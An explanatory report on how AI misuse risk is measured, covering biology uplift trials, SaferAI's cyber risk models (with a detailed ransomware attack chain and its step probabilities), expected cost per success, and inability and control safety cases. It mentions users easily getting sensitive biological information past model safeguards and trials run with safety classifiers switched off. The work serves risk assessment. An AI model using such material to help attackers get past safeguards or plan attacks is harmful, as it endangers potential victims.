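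Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, defends it as a snapshot of mid-2025 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and recommends repeating such studies regularly. Epoch AI suggests companies could run laboratory studies at fixed intervals, such as every six months, because running one for every new model may cost too much.

Repeating a trial is much harder than rerunning a benchmark because researchers have to recruit new people each time. The new participants will probably also have more experience with AI than the previous ones, so an increase in uplift may come partly from more skilled users. This makes models harder to compare, but users' improvement matters for safety. One interviewee said that people often want to know how well users would perform several years after a model's release, whereas a trial measures how well they perform now.

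### Substitute tasks

Success on a safe task may not carry over to a dangerous one. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That summer, novices who could use o3 and other models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than people without AI.

The laboratory tasks were also substitutes for an attacker's work. Participants never had to combine them into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. McCaslin and colleagues explain that researchers designing such tasks must choose whether to follow a whole process or study one step closely, and whether to allow several methods or equip the laboratory for only one. Every restriction leaves out something an attacker might try. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route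 doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

Researchers can't let trial participants carry out a real attack, and Gupta and colleagues describe some artificiality as unavoidable when studying weapons. Evaluators therefore have to judge how much a trial result should change estimates of the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to judge whether trial participants can stand in for real attackers. Forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently regarded such a result as serious but didn't expect the whole effect to carry over to real attacks. These are judgements, and there is no record of real attacks to check them against.

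### Objections that trials exaggerate the danger

Other critics think uplift studies make AI look too dangerous, partly because researchers sometimes switch off protections that ordinary users would face. Hong and colleagues, for example, switched off the models' safety classifiers, so their result applies to someone who can get around those classifiers.

Models' safeguards may not have been difficult to get around in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. However, this figure is self-reported, safeguards have changed since, and refusals were common in the hacking trial. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. Amazon's radiological result shows why this is useful. The original model exceeded the company's thresholds, but it no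 longer did when Amazon retested it with added protections.

A second objection, raised by Epoch AI, is that a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if it supplies infrastructure that an attacker starting from scratch would struggle to get. A suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up without anyone noticing. But Epoch AI also notes that quite a lot of people may already have access to one, and for them a trial in a working laboratory is more realistic than a trial without one.

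Critics also object to treating written plans as progress towards an attack. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found such tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for real attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* likewise recommends precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled tests, and argues against requiring assessments that lack rigour.

Gupta and colleagues' results show how misleading written work can be. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans that people wrote with the model as expert level or better for quality of instruction, yet the researchers found no material uplift in chemistry over what people could do with the internet. Without a control group, the high ratings might have looked like strong evidence of danger. Even with one, the graders had to estimate each plan's chance of success, and nobody could try the plans to check those estimates.

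### How extra resources change measured uplift

Giving both groups the same resource, such as a laboratory, can increase or decrease the measured difference between them, because the resource can make a model's help more useful or less necessary.

A resource increases uplift when it lets people act on help they could not otherwise use. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a laboratory. Most people in both groups succeeded in growing cells, and those with AI did somewhat better, although that difference could have been chance. Without the laboratory, nobody could have grown any cells, and the measured uplift would have been zero.

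Training in the use of AI can have a similar effect. Both groups in the trial received it, but only the AI group could apply it. Giving it to both was still sensible because, as McCaslin and colleagues warn, training only the AI group might accidentally teach its members some biology and so exaggerate the model's effect.

A model provides less uplift when participants have a resource that removes the obstacle the model would have helped with. Zhang and colleagues think this happened when they gave participants the key paper for one problem, and the expert's help in the Los Alamos trial may have had the same effect.

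A working laboratory can both increase and reduce the uplift a model provides, because it makes the model's advice about technique useful but its advice about finding equipment unnecessary. Hong and colleagues kept some of the difficulty of getting supplies by making participants choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models were often bad at this, so including the step may have done little to increase uplift.

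Gupta and colleagues' study shows that even a person's earlier work can affect how much a model helps them. They measured how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and, separately, how much it helped people revise a plan they had written without it. For at least one of the four weapon types, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions. A model might therefore help someone with no plan but make an existing plan worse, or the reverse.

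Gupta and colleagues compared each person's revised plan with their first, but nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra four hours. A group that spent the second day revising with only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

Evaluators therefore can't assume that a well-equipped attacker will gain either more or less from a model than a poorly equipped one. They have to consider which obstacles remain given the attacker's resources, and whether the model helps overcome them.

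### Remedies and their costs

Critics and researchers have proposed ways to make trials more like real attacks, or to make them easier to repeat. Most involve a trade-off.

| Remedy | Who suggests it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with doctoral or postdoctoral training | Zhang | Experts are scarce and expensive, so samples are smaller |
| Teams with different roles | Zhang | Each team gives only one result |
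| Larger pilots or longer trials | Hong and colleagues | Results take longer, and models change in the meantime |
| Repeating trials regularly | Active Site, Epoch AI | Every repeat needs new participants |
| Shared libraries of tasks | Interviewees of Paskov and colleagues | Organisations have to agree on suitable tasks |
| Fixed versions of models | Interviewees of Paskov and colleagues | Developers have to provide them, and they become outdated |
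| AI as a first grader | Gupta and colleagues | Researchers have to check its grades against experts' |

Using teams can add more to a trial's cost than evaluators might expect. Replacing 150 individuals with 150 teams of three, the team size in RAND's 2024 study, would take 450 people. Experts are also expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study lawyers but could only afford law students.

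Longer trials give participants time to learn, but also more time to drop out, share what they have learned or secretly use AI. They make most sense when the threat model includes an attacker who has months to practise. If evaluators mainly want to know whether a new model is better than the last one at the early steps, a shorter trial that records progress through each step may be enough.

Evaluators could also save money on grading. Amazon's study sent more than 7,000 invitations, collected plans from 527 people, and obtained four to six expert assessments of each plan. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could give preliminary scores for experts to check. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would also have AI agents try a task before people attempt it, which could cheaply reveal unclear instructions or unintended shortcuts. But an agent may not make the mistakes a person would,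 and the interviewees don't regard agents as a replacement for human participants.

Companies could also learn from releases they already make in stages. If one group of users gets a new model before another for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as limited computing capacity, researchers can compare the two groups without organising a full trial. This would work well for measuring ordinary uses such as programming, but it would be much less useful for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and the people planning them would try to hide their work.

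## Estimating real-world risk from test scores

Even an accurate test score doesn't measure how many attackers would use the model's abilities or how much damage they would do. Researchers have published several ways to assess these, including a checklist of questions about attackers and a simulation built on experts' estimates.

### Adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the technology company Cisco start from how engineers assess risk. Engineers identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and work out the consequences. A cyber benchmark identifies a hazard and helps evaluators estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also want evaluators to ask whether attackers would adopt the ability being tested and what harm would follow if they did.

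Evaluators expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. The impact depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people attempt attacks that used to require experts.

Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Attackers seem to have depended more on free web addresses, a complementary asset that a language model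 couldn't supply. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also think attackers may have been slow to adopt the models.

The case study concerns attackers who ask a chatbot for technical help. The researchers wrote 100 questions based on techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and phrased them neutrally, as an attacker hiding their purpose might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% to 99% of the questions. GPT-4 and Claude got a little over half right, and Gemini got a third right.

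Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots would help attackers learn and work somewhat faster, but not reach far more victims or save much money. A complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack, and the chatbots only sped up existing techniques.

The framework has no rule for weighing the factors, so two evaluators could apply it to the same model and disagree. The rating is also out of date because it applies to chatbots from 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they would worry more about openly available tools that automated a ransomware attacker's work inside a network, and AI agents have since done most of the work in several real attacks.

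They also discuss an objection to their whole approach, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so it may be safer to test for as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. They accept that any list of risk factors will be incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

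In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI put numbers on adoption and impact as well as capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which Swanda co-wrote, applies a general method that the researchers describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each kind of attack, they estimate the economic damage to expect in a year:

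Expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

AI could increase any of these four factors by drawing in new attackers, letting each one attack more often, making the attacks more likely to work or making them more damaging. The researchers built a separate risk model for each of nine scenarios, using RAND's five tiers to describe the attackers.

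| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Email fraud that redirects payments | Small companies, regional banks |
| Tier 2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Small and medium-sized organisations |
| Tier 2 | Phishing for login details to sell | Small and medium-sized companies |
| Tier 3 | Flooding online services with traffic | Banks, shops, telecoms companies |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized companies |
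| Tier 3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| Tier 4 | Sabotage | Regional power company |
| Tier 4 | Sabotage | Major power company |
| Tier 5 | Espionage | Large defence contractor |

The researchers favoured common, realistic attacks and left out any they didn't expect AI to help with, so their models can't show what share of all cyber attacks AI makes worse.

The researchers divided each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step. They then used police reports, security companies' data and past cases to estimate each factor for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

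The researchers used two benchmarks to connect the risk models to test scores. Cybench contains about 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It had no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank the flaws in several ways and combined the results.

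The researchers then converted each AI model's score into a position in the ranking, using a crude method. OpenAI's o3 had found five of BountyBench's 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, but it had missed 12 of those and found three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and o3's results suggest that a single difficulty scale fits AI models badly.

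### A ransomware attack from start to finish

The scenario the researchers studied in most depth is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The attackers are a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million. They have their own servers and tools but start without access to the victim's network, and they rent ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and basic security. The attackers break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt it and hope for a ransom of about $100,000.

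These resources affect the estimates from the start. To work out how many such groups exist, the researchers assumed that ransomware services have about 700 customers, about 200 of them groups with third-tier resources. They estimated that 80 of the 200 attack companies of this size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about ten of the 32 break in by exploiting a flaw.

The number of attempts depends on the group's staff rather than its money, because running costs are low and the group pays for the ransomware out of its takings. The researchers assumed that six people work on attacks, four do supporting work, and an average attempt takes about five days of one person's time. That would allow six attempts a week, but they thought a group of ten would struggle to manage so many and halved the figure, giving about 150 a year. An estimate based on past attacks was about 350 a year,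 and they settled on 200.

| Factor | Baseline estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (range 1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) |
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Moving to other computers | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Getting paid | About 30% |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the researchers put a 5% chance on a lower value and a 5% chance on a higher one. The percentages for the technical steps are fairly high because the group is already competent. A novice would start much lower, so the same AI model might raise a novice's chances more and still leave them below the group's.

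Multiplying the five percentages before payment gives about 11%. The scenario also includes steps at which the group rarely fails. Anterola and colleagues, who later reused the scenario's step probabilities, put the chance of completing the whole chain at about 8.4%. At that rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each would complete about 170 attacks a year, and about 50 victims would pay. The harm from each attack is any ransom plus the victim's recovery costs.

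This multiplication shows how the formula works, but it leaves out the uncertainty, which is large. At the bottom of both ranges, one group makes 75 attempts a year. At the top, 40 groups make 20,000. The most likely values also understate the average when a range extends further upwards than downwards. For quantities such as the number of groups, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

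Average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits on the number of groups, the average would be 13.5, although the most likely number is 10.

To estimate what AI would change, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert imagined that the attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. For every factor, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five tasks each. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and revised their answers. Researchers call this kind of exercise "expert elicitation", which is unrelated to eliciting an AI model's best performance.

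Much of the discussion concerned resources that AI might not provide. Some experts said the hardest part of entering the ransomware business was getting accepted by a ransomware service, not the technical work. One service, LockBit, had asked new customers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could instead use old, publicly available ransomware, though victims may be less willing to pay a group with no reputation. The experts agreed that AI could speed up technical work but were unsure whether groups would want the attention that more frequent attacks would bring.

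The experts also doubted that they could learn much about extortion from the benchmarks. A model that is good at hacking may be no better than its users at negotiating, and whether a company pays depends largely on its own policy. They expected AI to help more with breaking in, and some thought a model that could solve the hardest tasks might raise the chance of success at that step to nearly 100%.

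To combine the estimates, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the program picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values to get a total. Drawing every value from the same expert meant that the expert's general pessimism or optimism carried through to the total. The totals show how likely different amounts of harm are, given what the experts believed.

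The average harm with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals, so a minority of extreme outcomes accounted for much of it. Reporting only the average hides this, and the researchers suggest that decision-makers might find the chance of harm exceeding a given amount more useful. The experts' uncertainty also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

### Simulated experts

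Repeating this process for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these gaps compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Replacing human experts with simulated ones could therefore change a decision.

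In the simulated experts' estimates, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest increase was for email fraud, because AI could research victims as well as write to them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's doubts about phishing, which appear to conflict with this result, were mainly about AI's help with writing emails. The estimates showed no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weaker or stronger attackers more.

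Estimated harm fell in the scenarios for espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them, which is plausible given the false results in the 2025 espionage campaign. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so part of the apparent fall came from how they expressed uncertainty.

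In some cases the simulated experts also estimated less harm from a more capable AI than from a less capable one, although they had information showing that the more capable one could do everything the other could. SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the estimates more useful for comparing risks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models can substitute for expert panels and proposes a more rigorous way to evaluate the models. It cites an earlier study in which a model's ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's.

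### Expected cost per success

Irregular, the security testing company, has proposed a much simpler calculation. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker who can try again for $1 would spend an average of only $100 before succeeding. The company therefore recommends reporting this figure alongside the success rate:

Expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

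It gives two examples from its own tests of a leading AI model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model succeeded more often on the network challenge, but success there cost over four times as much. Part of the difference arose because Irregular let the model take up to 1,000 steps on the network challenge and only 100 on the other. Successful runs were cheaper than average, at $2.87 and $7.15, because the model stopped once it reached the goal.

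Both costs are within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker. But an expected cost is an average, so spending that much doesn't guarantee success. If the runs are independent, someone who spent $224 on the cryptography challenge would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The measure is useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is much less useful for assessing a spy with one well-defended target, who may get only one attempt. Irregular acknowledges this limit, and also that costs vary with an attacker's tools and skill, that prices change, and that live defences could make success more expensive as well as less likely. Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens too, so that readers can update the cost when prices fall.

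The formula includes only the cost of running the model. An attacker may also have to pay for staff, servers or a stolen password, and someone without Irregular's test software would need a substitute. The formula also leaves out how many people would attempt the attack and how much damage it would do. It could help someone estimate the number of attempts in SaferAI's formula, but it can't replace the other parts of that formula.

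If the model never succeeds, the formula cannot give a cost. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluators spent before stopping, since a failure after $10,000 of attempts is much more informative than a failure after $2.

### Shared errors and connected steps

Expected cost comes directly from test results, while SaferAI's estimates depend on experts who could all be wrong in the same way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper to the risk models, gives the example of experts who overestimate a risk because of a recent, widely discussed failure. Averaging their answers doesn't remove a shared error, and a simulation based on those answers could make the result look more certain than it is.

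SaferAI's researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges. Only some did, and the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This comparison can identify experts who may be overconfident, but the researchers acknowledge that the whole group could still be far from the truth. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, possibly after overlooking it.

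The reviewers of the baselines may have had a similar problem, because they saw finished risk models and could have shifted their own estimates towards those models' numbers. The researchers suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more. Simulated experts probably share even more errors, since they all come from the same AI model, and the researchers think the five characters may have been too alike.

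Treating the steps of an attack as independent can also distort the result. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate for one step is 60%, which gives 36% for two steps if the steps are treated as independent. But the skilled groups complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 9% of the time, so the true average is 45%. The error is much larger for long attacks.

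SaferAI asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the attacker had completed the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities is mathematically correct, but the experts had to consider that groups that get that far are probably more skilled than average. They also had to combine repeated uses of the same technique into one number. The researchers admit that this was difficult and may have made the estimates worse.

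The risk models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, but a real attacker might get into a network and leave traces that help defenders catch them later. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a related problem with AI models, which may do well on separate tasks but fail to link them or recover from mistakes. For an AI model working alone, these failures suggest that high scores on separate tasks would overstate the chance of completing the whole attack, although Irregular concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

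Step probabilities may not carry over from one kind of attack to another either. Anterola and colleagues borrowed the ransomware figures to illustrate an attack like the one in The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. In SaferAI's estimates, AI helped most with getting in and running code, whereas AI models in the simulated network mainly got stuck moving between computers and taking data out. Changing the probabilities for those two steps within a plausible range moved the chance of success from about 5% to about 12%.

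### When a benchmark reaches its limit

For its 2025 estimates, SaferAI assumed an AI model that could solve about half of Cybench. The researchers also asked about a hypothetical model that could solve nearly all of it, but warned readers not to treat the results as a forecast. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, roughly the level that had been hypothetical months earlier.

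An AI model that barely solves the hardest Cybench challenge gets the same risk estimate as one that can also attack a whole network. To extend the curve past that challenge, experts would have to guess what abilities lie beyond it and how those abilities would help an attacker. Their estimates of quantities already varied most for the hardest tasks, so extending the curve would add uncertainty where it was already greatest.

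SaferAI's researchers had tried to avoid this by looking for benchmarks that no model had mastered, and they recommend adding others. Anterola and colleagues dropped Cybench and used The Last Ones, a range that models still failed fairly often at the time. It measures a whole attack, so its results are also closer to the probability the formula needs. But it may soon be too easy, since OpenAI's newest models have completed the institute's harder Zero Energy range in every finished run.

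The experts' estimates apply to particular tasks, so an evaluator who switches from Cybench to The Last Ones can't put the new score into the curve that experts drew for Cybench. Someone has to ask the experts for new estimates or make assumptions instead.

### A later estimate and the lack of outcomes

Anterola and colleagues adapted SaferAI's approach, using their own assumptions, to estimate the harm if the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They started from cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year without AI, and their central estimate was that the model would add $67.9 billion.

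The estimate of added harm rises or falls in proportion to the $500 billion starting figure, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims don't report attacks.

About 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues left out AI's benefits to defenders, who already use it widely against these attacks. When they assumed that defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total fell to $30.7 billion. SaferAI's models also omit improvements in defence, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Both sets of estimates therefore describe what attackers might gain better than they predict total losses.

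The newer estimate is less developed than SaferAI's in that it gives single values and doesn't carry the uncertainty through a simulation. Anterola and colleagues present the number as an illustration and say measured data should eventually replace their assumptions.

That data is hard to get. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide successful attacks or never notice them. SaferAI compared its ransomware figures with past cases in which criminals carried out roughly three to six successful attacks a year. At 200 attempts and an 8.4% chance of success, a group would complete about 17 attacks and be paid for about five. That second figure is similar to the past cases if "successful" means that the victim paid. But SaferAI had used the same cases when choosing the number of attempts, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm the model.

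Even a good baseline wouldn't show whether the estimates for AI are right. SaferAI's researchers say that no objective data links a benchmark score to a change in real attacks. They would ideally use controlled uplift studies, but nobody can run one with a state's best hackers, and a trial can only measure existing AI. They defend expert estimates partly because these can cover future models. They also argue that publishing specific numbers lets critics pinpoint where they disagree, which is harder with a rating such as "moderate".

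The risk-modelling companion paper recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's judgement as a starting estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. Trials and incident reports could supply some of that evidence. A trial might test the estimate for a single step even if nobody could test the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues hope that incident reporting under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 will help. But seven months after SaferAI published its models, they still listed historical calibration as future work.

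### A biological counterpart

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply the method to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties. They had too little evidence to make an estimate, partly because no expert exercise had produced the necessary numbers. A suitable exercise would estimate how much AI helps at every stage of an attack, compare the results with an explicit baseline, and use a method that several companies accept.

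Some studies have done parts of this calculation. RAND's 2024 exercise compared teams with and without AI models but scored whole plans rather than individual stages. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but outsiders can't repeat them. SaferAI's elicitation goes step by step but concerns cyber attacks. There is also no agreed test for delivery, so an important part of the calculation would depend on opinion alone.

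A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling. So far, the closest thing to a published link between a biological test result and real-world harm is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk of a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters estimated that risk directly from the trial result, so we can't tell which obstacles they thought an attacker would still face.

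## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed and reporting what was not tested

A developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold before anyone knows how attackers will use it. No test reproduces the real attacker, and numerical estimates of the harm are too uncertain to settle the question. The developer therefore has to argue from the results it has, either that the model is too weak to be much use in a serious attack or that it is strong enough but safeguards will keep attackers from using it.

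### The argument from inability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) presents both arguments as safety cases. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. An inability safety case relies on the model's limited capabilities, while a control safety case relies on measures such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access.

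To argue from inability, the developer first works out how an attacker could cause severe harm and which abilities the model would have to supply. It then chooses safer tasks on which performance should correlate closely with those abilities, and tries to get the model to do its best on them. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous abilities, so severe misuse is implausible and stronger safeguards can wait.

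The researchers acknowledge that a threshold such as "meaningfully" helping an amateur build a biological weapon is abstract, and someone has to decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. They also acknowledge that ethics and cost rule out testing a whole attack, and that elicitation has no natural stopping point because some further improvement is always possible. A cautious developer could put in more effort than an attacker would, but the researchers think this is probably excessive and don't specify the right amount. The EU's Code of Practice requires only slightly less, since its signatories agree to at least match what attackers could realistically do.

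### Lower bounds and better attackers

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because when a model fails, the evaluators may not have found the right way to use it. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several.

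Google DeepMind's researchers cite the same improvement as a reason for thorough elicitation. The two sides therefore agree that weak elicitation can hide an ability, but they disagree about whether evaluators can ever elicit abilities thoroughly enough to treat a failure as good evidence that the ability is missing.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, but only if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators have some advantages because they can test a version of the model without refusal training or train it specifically for a dangerous task, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are hard to judge because the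 relevant information is classified.

Their objection rules out proof of safety, but a decision about misuse doesn't require an upper limit on everything a model could do. They acknowledge that evaluators need to consider only what people could get the model to do. The same tests can therefore support a reasonable inability argument for a novice but an unconvincing one for a state.

The comparison is difficult even for novices, because a novice can download a scaffold that an expert wrote. Evaluators are in effect competing with whoever publishes the best method while the model is in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that an outsider might discover a technique that works through ordinary access to a model. Many users could then suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

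Barnett and Thiergart see a reason to be less concerned about highly skilled attackers, who may find it easier to do the work themselves than to coax it out of a model. They make an exception for models that exceed human abilities or make attacks much cheaper. That exception now matters in cyber operations, since models can find and exploit unknown flaws within hours.

### Safety margins

Developers usually respond to this uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Because they can't test continuously, they set a lower pass mark that a model should reach first. They have measured the gap between the two in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. This buffer is meant to give them time to prepare safeguards.

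A buffer against future progress doesn't correct for abilities that evaluators have missed in the current model. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest basing a margin on how much models improve through work done after their initial training, such as fine-tuning. If a model fails at a harmful task but this work could close the gap, evaluators should treat the misuse as plausible. This approach suits the problem of attackers' resources well, because a group with money and skilled staff could do the work itself.

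A buffer is useful only if abilities grow fairly predictably. Google DeepMind's researchers think they do, citing a study that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points while extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing. Sudden jumps on individual tasks rarely exceeded 50 points. The researchers add that less predictable progress requires a larger buffer, and that extremely unpredictable progress would make adequate protection impractical.

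Barnett and Thiergart reply that the abilities meant to give early warning might appear only shortly before the dangerous ones, or at the same time. The benchmark evidence doesn't rule this out, because an error of 20 points could cancel out a buffer of ten. The Google DeepMind researchers' claim is also about progress relative to computing, data and research effort, not calendar time, so a buffer measured in months offers less protection when research speeds up.

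In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI publicly justifies its pass marks. It used four tests to judge whether the model met its High threshold in biology, which covers help given to novices. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a success.

| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
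| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment provides a margin against one specific error, and it determined the result on the tacit knowledge test. Three of the four scores were above their pass marks, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. It noted that laboratory uplift studies might change that conclusion.

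The pass marks are less cautious. Three of them are set at roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and the fourth is the experts' consensus score. A novice could benefit from a model that is only as good as an average expert, so a developer that waits for a model to outperform most experts may act too late.

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests OpenAI used, narrowly on one (0.528 against 0.600) and well below on another (0.45 against 0.75). OpenAI had set the pass marks with help from outside experts, called them preliminary and said most were difficult to set. It also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse, which is the kind of advantage Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to have. It concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards.

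This is an inability argument, although OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The two positions are compatible if the pass marks leave enough room for what the tests missed, but OpenAI doesn't say how much room it allowed. The tests also concentrate on biological design, while OpenAI lists creative ideation among the other important bottlenecks. An expert already good at design might want the model's help with something else.

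### Combining evidence

Developers can also avoid relying on one kind of test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current best practice for cyber thresholds is to judge the accumulated evidence from several evaluations and other sources. It recommends checking whether the model does significantly better than other available resources at:

- planning an attack
- finding a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
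- gaining higher privileges within a system
- attacking a hardened target on its own

The Forum wants developers to consider these abilities together because they may reinforce one another. But it doesn't say how to weigh them, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. So two companies could follow the guidance carefully and reach different decisions from the same results.

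Goldstein and Sastry group the evidence under plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu). Evaluators first ask whether a system can do the harmful task at all, which experts can investigate by red-teaming. They then ask how well it does the task, including how reliable, cheap and easy to use it is and whether it is better than the attacker's other tools. Benchmarks, experiments and cost models help here. Finally, they look at whether people use the system this way, who those people are and how often they do so.

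Observing how people use a technology can correct mistaken threat models. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Similarly, evaluators might expect terrorists to ask a model about chemistry, but the terrorists might use it to plan the logistics of an attack.

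Evidence of use arrives too late to inform the first decision about a new model, so the stages are more useful for revising that decision than for making it.

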